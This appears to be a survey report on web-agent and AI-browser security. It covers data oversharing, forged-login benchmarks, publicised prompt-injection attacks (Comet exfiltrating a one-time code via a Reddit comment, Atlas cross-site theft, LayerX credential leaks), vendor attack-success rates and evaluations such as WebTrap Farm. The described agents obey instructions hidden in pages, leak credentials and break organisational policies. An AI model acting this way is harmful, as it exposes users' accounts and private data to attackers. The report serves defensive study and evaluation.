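An agent can also disclose too much on an honest site without any attack. *AgentDAM* (2025) tests this on working copies of real websites by giving the agent private data and checking each of its actions for leaks. Any use of a sensitive detail counts as a leak unless the task requires it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude models all tended to use details they did not need. An instruction designed to prevent this reduced the leaks.

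Web agents can disclose sensitive information through the actions they choose as well as the text they type. *AgentTell* (2026) tests agents that learn a secret on one site and then do a task on another, where some actions would reveal the secret and a more general one would not. For example, an agent that has read about a pregnancy on a patient portal might choose a shop's filter for expectant parents, although an ordinary search would find the product. The study covers six models and 9,760 sessions. It also cites a 2026 finding that web agents overshare about five times more through actions than through typed text.

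A tool that scans form entries for card numbers and passwords would miss most of these disclosures. Checking the site's address would not help, because the shop is genuine and the agent discloses the information through its choice of button.

### Checking the address

Forged login pages are easier to detect, because a password belongs to a particular site. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven models on logins for 15 fictional services. Each forged page had a genuine counterpart, so they could measure leaks separately from failures to log in to the real service. In one condition, the agent had no security guidance; in another, it had the service's official address and an instruction to enter credentials only if the page's domain matched exactly.

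| Model | Leaks, no guidance | Genuine logins missed | Leaks, with address check | Genuine logins missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 25.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 18.8% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 25.0% | 22.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% | 0.0% |
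| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 5.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

With the check, every model leaked less, and five of the seven also completed more genuine logins. The check can improve both because it gives the agent a reason to trust genuine pages as well as to reject forged ones. A general instruction to act safely and use good judgement helped much less. It lowered GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 70.3%, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with it.

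The two Claude models' remaining leaks probably come from forged pages that used the correct domain over an unencrypted connection, where others on the network could read the password. This was one of eight kinds of deception, all equally common in the test, so an agent that compared domains perfectly but ignored the missing encryption would leak in 12.5% of cases. Sonnet 5 leaked in 12.5% and Opus 4.8 in 12.0%. Ahmed and colleagues confirm that this case gets past the instruction, which mentions only the domain. Rewording the instruction might therefore remove most of these leaks.

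Warnings that do not supply an address can also help, but how much they disrupt legitimate tasks varies. In *ScamWorld*, one sentence telling agents that some sites may be scams, and to check before paying or sharing details, reduced the share of harmful final actions by 24 percentage points and the completion of tasks on legitimate sites by only 3 points. In CredLeakBench, a user request to verify the site before logging in reduced GPT-5-mini's leaks from 59.9% to 9.4%, but the model then missed 46.9% of genuine logins, compared with none after a neutral request. Roy and colleagues found that telling agents to stop and consider the site's safety before submitting anything cut leaks of critical data from 72.7% to 49.4% on average, but only from 82.3% to 77.4% for Llama 4 Scout.

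### Keeping the password away from the model

Instructions work only if the model follows them, but a password manager can enforce the same rule in software. The user stores each password with the address of its site, and the program fills it in only if the address matches, the connection is encrypted and the site's security certificate is valid. The model requests the login and receives the result but not the password, so it cannot type the password into a forged form or reveal it in a comment, whatever instructions a page contains.

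Such a program should refuse all eight kinds of deception in CredLeakBench, since each involves a wrong address, an unencrypted connection or a certificate warning. This is an untested prediction based on how the rule works, because Ahmed and colleagues tested instructions and a tool for checking addresses but left the decision to the model.

The rule will sometimes block a genuine login, for example when a company moves its login page to a new domain. Someone then has to approve the new address. If the agent can do this itself, an attacker will try to persuade it to approve a malicious one. The harness must also keep the filled field out of the screenshots and page code that it sends to the model.

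Checking a site's address does not protect the password if an attacker has compromised the site. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that browsers that fill in forms automatically can put private values into hidden fields, and that malicious scripts can read passwords once the passwords are on the page.

Card numbers are harder to protect this way because a card works at any shop. A user may want the agent to buy from a shop they have never used, and a saved address cannot show whether that shop is honest. A single-use card number or a low spending limit reduces the possible loss, but the agent can still pay for something that never arrives.

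### Asking the user and holding less

For a new shop, the agent can ask the user before it submits the card number. The request should show the site's address, the data to be submitted and the reason for submitting it, rather than a screenshot, because a well-made forgery could mislead the user too. If each form carries a risk h of a leak and the user wrongly approves a share m of the harmful requests, confirmation reduces the risk to h × m. With LoginTrap's rate of 86% as h, the risk falls to 8.6% if the user approves one harmful request in ten, and to 43% if the user approves half.

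The value of m probably rises with the number of requests. If one form in a thousand is forged, the user will see 999 genuine requests for every forged one and may stop reading the requests. *EIA* argues that attackers can also blend an attack into a page so well that human supervision becomes unreliable. A useful measurement of m would have to come from people who approve such requests every day, because participants in a short test are likely to pay more attention.

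Confirmation also requires the user to be available. In another part of CredLeakBench, agents monitored an inbox that received a forged message about a real matter, such as an unpaid bill. To finish the task safely, the agent had to ignore the link and log in at the real address, which it could find in its records. GPT-5-mini did this most often, in 27.7% of 672 cases, but leaked data in another 10.4%. Opus 4.8 never leaked data and never logged in. In the full set of 768 cases, it flagged the request 722 times instead. This works well if the user reads the warning and pays the bill, but not if they are away and expect the agent to handle everything.

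The last option is to give the agent less information. In a related CredLeakBench test, users asked agents only to sort an inbox, but the agents held the user's full set of account data. In runs with forged messages, the rate at which agents leaked some of that data ranged from 1.8% (Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5) to about 41% (Llama-3.1-8B). They could have sorted the messages without the account data. They would then have been unable to act on genuine requests to log in, but the user had not explicitly asked them to do that.

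When a task needs a login, the user can give the agent access to that one account and nothing else. This limits the damage from a mistake, because the forged pages often led to a second form, and agents that had given their password usually went on to enter identity and financial details as well. However, someone has to decide in advance what each task requires, and an agent that reaches an unexpected but genuine request for a date of birth will have to stop and ask.

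## AI browsers on the market: attacks found and figures published since 2025

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in web agent, usually in a panel beside the page. The user may already be logged in to email, a bank and an employer's systems in that browser, so the agent can often reach these accounts even when its task requires none of them. Since 2025, security researchers have demonstrated attacks that exploit this access in publicly available AI browsers.

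### A request to summarise a page

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In their demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit post, and the agent followed instructions hidden in one of the comments. It read the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and requested a one-time login code. It then found the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account, with no action from the user beyond asking for the summary.

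A harness that limited the agent to the actions its task needed would have stopped this attack without having to recognise the hidden text. Summarising one page requires only reading it, not opening Gmail or posting a comment. A password manager would not have helped, because the agent never typed a password.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched, and Brave published its findings a week later. Later tests showed that Perplexity had still not fully blocked this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. A patch can block the text that researchers submitted without blocking other texts with the same effect.

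Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), published in October, described another attack on Comet and one on Fellou, a smaller AI browser. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that Brave's post did not make clear whether either company had fixed its flaw. Brave was building its own browsing agent and had an interest in finding weaknesses in competitors' products. Its demonstrations still show that the attacks were possible, but not how often such attacks would succeed.

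### What a page can reach through the agent

Ordinary browsers use the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, to limit what malicious pages can do. The policy stops a page from one origin (roughly, a site's address) from reading or changing a page from another. A malicious page therefore cannot read a bank page open in another tab or embedded in the malicious page itself. The same-origin policy did not stop the Comet attack, because the policy restricts pages and the agent was acting with the user's own access.

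In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven AI browsers handle this boundary. They ran the tests by hand in January and February 2026 and presented the results in April. The last column of the table shows whether the agent typed text because the page told it to.

| Product | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
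|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data from another site, an attacker needs the agent to read that site and then send the data out. Copilot was the only product that freely read tabs from different sites, but it appeared unable to type into a page, so a malicious page would have had no obvious way to get the data out.

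Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the complete theft in Atlas's Agent Mode in two tests. In the first, a page took data from another site's page embedded in it, and in the second, the embedded page took data from the page around it. The second attack is the more realistic danger, because embedded pages seldom contain private information today, whereas an embedded advertisement on an email site appears beside the user's messages.

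Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also had the access needed for such a theft, but they refused the simple injected instructions that the researchers tried. The study did not try to develop sophisticated injections, so these refusals are weak evidence that the browsers would resist a determined attacker. Its count of four risky browsers therefore includes one in which the researchers demonstrated a theft and three in which a theft would depend on an injection they did not have.

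Claude for Chrome and Atlas's Agent Mode could also read passwords that the page masked with dots.

Some products also carried information from one site to another in their memory of past conversations. For example, Comet combined facts from several pages that the researchers had visited earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how an attacker might exploit this. An agent visits a forged bank page and may even recognise it as a forgery, but the false telephone number on the page stays in its memory. When the user later asks for the bank's number, the agent gives the false one. This attack requires no injected instruction, and the harm occurs in a later run in which the agent never visits the malicious page.

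Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. According to the paper, Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not replied, but a University of Washington press release lists Perplexity among the companies that declined. OpenAI's objection has some basis, because in the test behind the last column the user's own prompt told the agent to follow the page's instructions, something an unsuspecting user would not write.

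The Roesner and Kohlbrenner project page, last updated in April 2026, reports no fixes. It advises caution, while the paper recommends avoiding AI browsers for now. Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among the more restricted products, supported the work with gifts.

### Credentials copied from a work account

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, June 2026) describes an attack that LayerX, a browser security company, tested on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user asked the agent to play a game on a malicious page. All six agents copied login credentials from the user's work files on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and gave them to the attacker without objecting. The credentials were a harmless test file.

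LayerX lists the flaw as fixed in Atlas. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. Anthropic tried to fix the flaw, but LayerX says the patch failed. LayerX sent the first five reports in October 2025 and the one to Anthropic in January 2026, so the original tests were at least five to eight months old when the news appeared.

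LayerX reports failures in all six products but does not state how many times it tried each one, so the result does not establish a 100% success rate for the attacks. Estimating how often an agent obeys an attacker requires a fixed number of attempts and a count of both successes and failures.

### The rates that developers publish

Anthropic publishes such counts in security posts and in system cards, the test reports that accompany its new models. For a November 2025 post on prompt injection in browser use, Anthropic tested four models against an adaptive attacker, which changes its text in response to earlier results. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded.

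| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

The improved safeguards made a large difference, while the earlier ones hardly helped Opus 4.5. The fact that a product has safeguards is therefore weak evidence that it is secure, unless someone has measured their effect.

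The 1.4% is a share of attempts, so it does not show how many environments the attacker eventually broke into. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If there were 3,000, with 100 in each of 30 environments, 42 would have succeeded. Those 42 could all have been in one environment, which would point to a single weak spot. They could also have included at least one success in every environment, which would mean that a patient attacker could eventually breach them all.

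Newer models resist attacks better. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved most in resisting prompt injection, including in browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result as no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with that result. The result is stronger evidence if the attacker could adapt and retry than if each scenario used one fixed attack text.

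Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in it, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

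*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, found no published safety evaluations, benchmark results or third-party tests for Perplexity's Comet. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but no results for Comet itself.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability h and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − h)^n, the same formula used for harm over a run.

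The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results that can be compared with this formula. They come from a test of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan, but the test was not specific to browsers.

| Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The attack success rate rose from 4.7% for a single attempt to 63% after 100 attempts. It would have risen even higher if every attempt were equally likely to work. Some situations probably resist nearly every attack while others fall quickly, so further attempts often fail against the resistant ones. Developers therefore need to measure both rates, because the rate for many attempts cannot be calculated from the rate for one.

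An attacker can also spread attempts over many users. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious comment and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, about 20 users are harmed. An attacker who can test texts on their own copy of the product may succeed much more often, because they can publish only a text that has already worked. The attack success rate after many attempts therefore matters even to users who encounter only one malicious page.

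Published attack success rates for the same developer's models differ widely depending on the setting and how success is counted. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in one coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model worked through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The 57.1% is not comparable with the 1.4% for Opus 4.5, which is the share of all attempts that succeeded, in a different setting.

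The same mistake is easier to make when comparing figures from different developers, because each chooses its own attacks, tasks and definition of success. A developer that searches harder for successful attacks will also report a worse number. A fair comparison needs the same test for every model, which Gray Swan's benchmark provides. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's results for up to 15 attempts.

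| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. The gap between Anthropic's models and the others is large, but these figures cover prompt injection in general. An AI browser also has a harness and its own safeguards, so this table can't be used to rank Atlas against Claude for Chrome.

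### What the safeguards do

Some safeguards limit which sites the agent can visit. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google restricts the agent in Chrome to sites related to the user's task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Google decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence that decision. Blocking banks would not have prevented the Comet attack, which used Reddit, Gmail and a Perplexity account. Restricting the agent to related sites would have prevented it, provided that Gmail was classed as unrelated to summarising a Reddit post.

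Other safeguards require the user's approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive operations, while Comet continues on its own once started. Asking only before purchases would not have caught the Comet attack or the one by LayerX, because neither involved buying anything. LayerX recommends asking before the agent reads from a logged-in account, and Chaikin and Sahib recommend asking before it sends an email.

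There is some evidence that approval helps. In the University of Washington tests, requests for confirmation often stopped the researchers' simple injections. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies in which people overlooked or ignored warnings and frequent permission requests led to less secure behaviour.

A guard can check the agent's actions as well as the pages it reads. Chaikin and Sahib recommend comparing every proposed action with the user's request. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic uses classifiers as guards, and that Microsoft has a similar tool and also marks untrusted text so that the agent can tell it from the user's instructions.

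The best evidence for such measures is the fall from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5. If the attacks were equally strong in both conditions, the improved safeguards stopped about five out of six attacks that would have got past the model. The figure does not show which safeguards stopped them, because it covers all the safeguards together.

### Whether more layers are enough

The case for layered defences is that an attack has to get through all of them. If 1.4% of attacks get past the model and its safeguards, and the user wrongly approves one harmful action in ten, only 0.14% of attacks succeed. Most pages contain no attack, so the risk on an ordinary day of browsing would be very small. But OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and PYMNTS describes Anthropic's rate of about 1% as still a meaningful risk.

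The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, but one well-made page can deceive the agent, the guard and the user alike.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the weakness is structural. The same-origin policy used to keep sites apart regardless of what a page contained, but when a browser's agent can read and act across sites, that separation is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Better training can improve this resistance, but a model's behaviour varies, so training cannot provide the guarantee that a fixed rule in the browser can.

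The agent's history, which AI browsers also keep, adds to the problem. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) explains that this history can mix text from Reddit with text from Gmail, which an ordinary browser would keep apart. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits similarly traces the danger to data that moves without adequate controls between separate zones of trust: the conversation, the model's servers, each website and the wider internet.

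Some attacks also bypass the model's judgement. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found in July 2026 that any other extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read Gmail, Google Docs and the calendar. Claude for Chrome did not check whether a request really came from the user. The flaw was in the software around the model, so testing how well the agent resists malicious pages would not have revealed it. Manifold rated the flaw more severe when the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, which suggests that requiring approval is still useful as a last safeguard.

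The falling attack success rates are real progress, but they address only part of the structural argument, because the expected loss depends on both how often attacks succeed and what the agent can reach when they do. Better models and classifiers make attacks succeed less often, while separating sites and accounts limits what a deceived agent can reach.

That separation is easy when the task is to summarise one page, but harder when the task requires moving information between accounts, such as finding a booking in the user's email, comparing it with their calendar and changing it on an airline's site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest recording where each piece of information came from and limiting where it can go. The browser could, for example, let the agent send the booking number only to the airline. Someone would still have to define such rules for each task or build a system that can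 infer them reliably. Until then, an AI browser is much easier to justify for tasks on public pages, with no accounts logged in, than for tasks that involve the user's email.

### Ordinary page errors

None of the developers' figures above measures how often an agent recovers from a failed page load or a click that does nothing. In the table of contents of one Anthropic system card, the chapter on agent safety lists malicious use and prompt injection, with separate parts for coding, computer use and browser use, but no heading for recovery from page errors. A developer's general score on web tasks would reflect recovery only indirectly, because it also depends on how hard the tasks were and how many faults occurred.

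A buyer cannot tell from an attack success rate whether an AI browser will reload a page after a lost connection or check the list of orders before paying again.

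## Why robustness over many steps is hard to measure: the WebTrap Farm evaluation

Developers publish no figures for recovery from page errors, probably in part because recovery happens over a whole run, which is harder to test than a single reply.

To test robustness to a single prompt, a tester can send the same prompt to every model and judge the replies. But a web agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. Suppose a tester plants a malicious review on one deodorant's page. One agent opens that page, while another sorts the results by price, buys a different product and never sees the review. Neither does anything harmful, but the second agent's run provides no evidence of whether it would resist the attack. The tester therefore has to record what each agent encountered as well as what it did.

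### Counting the tests

Suppose a run has 20 steps and the tester wants to try five types of fault. With one fault per run, there are 20 × 5 = 100 tests. With faults at two different steps, there are 190 pairs of steps and 25 combinations of fault types for each pair, which makes 4,750 tests. With faults at three different steps, there are 142,500 tests.

All of these tests involve one agent on one task. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of four minutes per run for its own tests. At that rate, running every two-fault test once would take about 13 days on one machine, and running each ten times would take more than four months.

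The count also assumes that the steps stay the same, but the first fault changes what the agent does next. A second fault planned for step 12 may hit a product page in one run and the payment page in another. Similarly, Syros and colleagues point out that the number of possible attacks grows exponentially with the number of steps in the run, possible wordings and places where an attacker can put text.

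Software testers don't try every combination either. One method reviewed in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) chooses faults by tracing which data the result depends on. For the deodorant purchase, this would mean testing the product page, the choice of size and the order, and ignoring pictures that fail to load. The method is harder to use on a web agent, which may take a different route each time. The paper avoids this problem by fixing the model's proposed actions before injecting any faults. This makes its tests repeatable, but they measure only the software that carries out the actions, not how the model responds to an error.

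Testers control the input when they test a single prompt, but they have less control over what an agent sees during a run. This difference matters more than the large number of possible tests, which isn't enough to show that runs are harder to test than prompts. Many of the 4,750 tests would give nearly the same information, and nobody can test every possible wording of a single prompt either. Testers can regain some control by starting every agent from the same saved point in a run, as *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* did with earlier failures, but the agent then continues from a history that it may never have produced itself.

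Most tests of agents leave out faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, varied inputs and injected faults, which none of the six earlier benchmarks it was compared with did. *WebForge* (2026) argues that controlled test sites overstate robustness because they have no pop-ups, cookie banners or network delays. WAREX, StressWeb and BreakingWeb add such disturbances, but each covers only a small part of the possible combinations.

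### Repeating the same task

An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt, even if the task has not changed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task on each attempt has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of completing it eight times in a row.

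The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls. It suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a program, test them all and keep the best. It is much less suitable for an agent that places orders, because a failed attempt may already have spent money.

To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

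pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 80%.

Yao and colleagues tested customer-service agents that change orders and bookings through software tools, without a browser. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

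An agent's average success rate p does not determine its pass^8, which can be anywhere from p^8, if all tasks are equally hard for it, to p, if it always completes some tasks and never completes the rest. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks across 20 web applications. The two best agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3%. Based on that figure alone, their pass^8 could be anywhere from 2% to 62%.

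*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) repeated tasks from OSWorld, which covers desktop programs as well as browsers. The last column of the table is calculated from the first.

| Model | One run | All three runs | All three, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
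| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

These agents were much more consistent than the last column suggests, because their failures were concentrated in certain tasks. But over ten attempts at each task, GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once and only about 36% every time, so it succeeded only some of the time on roughly four tasks in ten.

Models choose their words partly at random. Removing that randomness made two of three smaller models more consistent and the third less consistent, and all three still failed some tasks that they had completed in another run. Claude's rate of completing the same task three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when the look of the screen changed in ways that did not affect the task.

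Some of the inconsistency came from vague task instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote them to state more clearly what the scoring required, GPT-5's rate for three successes rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. An agent that interprets a vague instruction differently each time will get a low pass^k even if it handles errors well.

An agent's average score can also stay the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), one agent scored 52.5% in both of its runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time.

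### A harmless twin for every attack

Repeated runs show how consistently an agent avoids a harmful action, but not why. An agent may refuse to download a suspicious file, or it may fail to find the download button, which is a capability failure.

Wu and colleagues designed WebTrap Farm to separate the two cases. It has 505 attack tasks, of which 160 are harmful requests from the user, 158 are prompt injections and 187 are deceptive page designs. Each task has a harmless version that requires the same interaction. For example, where an attack page is designed to trick the agent into downloading a file, the page in the harmless version openly tells the agent to download it. Where the user asks the agent to post a biased statement on a forum, the user in the harmless version asks for a positive statement on the same forum.

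If the agent performs the harmful action, the attack succeeds. If it does not, the researchers check the twin. They count the failed attack as a defence if the agent completed the twin, and as a capability failure if it did not. They then leave out the capability failures:

attack success rate = successful attacks / (successful attacks + defences)

Suppose that 30 of 100 attacks succeed, 30 fail although the agent completes their twins, and 40 fail and the agent also fails their twins. The uncorrected rate is 30%. The corrected rate excludes the last 40 attacks, because they provide no evidence about the agent's defences, so it is 30/60, or 50%.

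The correction works best when an agent either always or never manages to operate a given page. Suppose an agent manages to operate any page in a random 60% of attempts, and takes the harmful action in half of those. Of 100 attacks, 30 would succeed. The agent would complete the twins of 42 of the 70 failed attacks, so the corrected rate would be 30/(30 + 42), or about 42%, instead of 50%. The rate would be too low because some capability failures would be counted as defences when the agent happened to complete the twin. Running each twin several times would show how often this happens.

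A script on the page records which buttons the agent clicks and what it enters in forms, so Wu and colleagues could apply the same test to commercial agents whose internal records they could not see.

### What the model and the harness contribute

Across six open-source harnesses, each tested with seven models, the overall attack success rate was 32.55%. Two commercial agents had lower rates, 15.14% for Gemini Computer Use and 16.85% for Claude Computer Use. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to stronger safeguards, but they tested each commercial agent only with its own model, so the difference could also come from the models.

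The overall figures include attacks in which the user asks for something harmful. For an honest user, the rates for attacks from pages are more relevant, and these were higher for both commercial agents. Gemini Computer Use carried out 1.45% of the harmful requests but was misled by 25.51% of the deceptive pages. Claude Computer Use carried out 9.59% of the requests and was misled by 22.12% of the pages.

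The harmful requests are the part of WebTrap Farm most like a single-prompt test, because the danger is visible in the user's first message. A model's results on these requests did not predict how well it resisted injections. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the six open harnesses.

| Model | Harmful request | Prompt injection | Deceptive page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.25% | 36.03% | 22.55% |
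| GPT-5.2 | 5.52% | 36.48% | 33.97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.81% | 37.59% | 29.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.03% | 31.19% | 33.72% |
| GPT-4o | 32.15% | 35.86% | 46.57% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 44.73% | 29.48% | 38.99% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.94% | 27.78% | 42.25% |

The three models best at refusing harmful requests were also the three that prompt injections redirected most often. The exact order means little, because the redirection rates differ by less than ten points and each model's rate leaves out the tasks it was unable to perform. But a developer who tested these models only with harmful requests would not have learned that Opus 4.5 followed more than a third of the injections.

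The harness made at least as much difference as the model. After the correction for capability, the share of attacks GPT-4o resisted ranged from 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0 to 83.79% in Agent-E. This 41-point gap is more than twice the gap between the best and worst models' averages over all harnesses. In Agent-E, GPT-4o also resisted more attacks than Opus 4.5.

Skyvern 2.0 was also the most capable harness. It could be scored on 85.25% of the tasks, against 61.33% for Agent-E. But it resisted only 58.01% of attacks, the second-lowest rate of the six harnesses, while Agent-E resisted 79.76%. Without the correction, the attack success rate would be about 36% of all tasks for Skyvern 2.0 and 12% for Agent-E, a ratio of nearly three to one. With it, the rates are 42% and 20%, or about two to one. Agent-E therefore looked safer partly because it could not operate some of the pages, but most of the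 gap remains.

Wu and colleagues repeated the whole test three times with two of the models. The standard deviation of the rates averaged only 1.73 percentage points, so another run would probably give similar totals. Similar totals do not mean that the same attacks succeeded each time, as the results from *ComponentBench* show.

### Where attacks stop

To find out which part of a harness stopped an attack, Wu and colleagues examined records of runs in which the agent had defended itself. They divided each step into reading the page, planning and acting, and marked whether the attacker's goal was present at each stage. For attacks from pages, they credited the defence to the point where the goal last disappeared, because an agent can ignore a malicious field at one step and return to it later.

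Agent-E stopped 79% of the attacks from pages while reading the page, because it extracts only the text and elements that seem relevant to the task. Skyvern 1.0 stopped most of them during planning, when it repeatedly compares its plan with the user's goal. Hardly any harness stopped an attack while carrying out an action, and the four that use fixed rules to turn plans into actions never did. By then the attack consists of an ordinary click or form entry.

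The researchers then changed one part of a harness at a time. They used GPT-4o throughout, with 100 attacks from users or 100 from pages. Each percentage is the share of attacks reaching a stage that were stopped there.

| Change | Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E: less detailed instructions for interpreting the user's goal | Interpreting the goal | 75.61% | 53.85% |
| Browser-Use (vision): warnings about risk removed | Planning | 73.91% | 43.48% |
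| Agent-E: warnings about risk removed | Planning | 92.86% | 69.77% |
| Agent-E: every page element shown to the model | Reading the page | 56.94% | 50.70% |
| Skyvern 1.0: reminder of the user's goal removed | Planning | 70.73% | 54.05% |
| Agent-E: user's original request given to the planner | Planning | 19.35% | 43.59% |

The first three rows concern harmful requests from users, and the other three concern attacks from pages. The last change is the most useful because it adds a protection rather than removing one. In Agent-E, one component can summarise a page's malicious instruction as a step in the plan, which the next component then trusts. When the planner could also see the user's request, the share of attacks it stopped, among those that reached it, more than doubled.

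The evidence for filtering the page is weaker. The percentages match 41 of 72 attacks before the change and 36 of 71 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the rows shows the effect on the overall attack success rate either, because an attack that gets past one stage may fail at the next.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy cautioned that fixed attacks soon become outdated. They also cautioned that some of the broader comparisons, such as text against screenshots or one planner against several, are between whole harnesses that differ in other ways too.

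### Completing the task within the rules

WebTrap Farm scores whether an agent does something harmful, while most other tests score whether it finishes the task. ST-WebAgentBench, by Levy and colleagues, scores both. It has 375 tasks in three business applications, with 3,057 policies attached, such as asking before deleting a record or staying out of financial reports. The policies have a fixed order of priority, so if the organisation requires new projects to be private, the agent should keep a project private even when the user asks for a public one.

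The main measure, Completion under Policy, counts a task only if the agent finishes it and breaks none of its policies:

CuP = (tasks completed with no violation) / (all tasks)

Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore involved a violation, which an ordinary success rate would not show.

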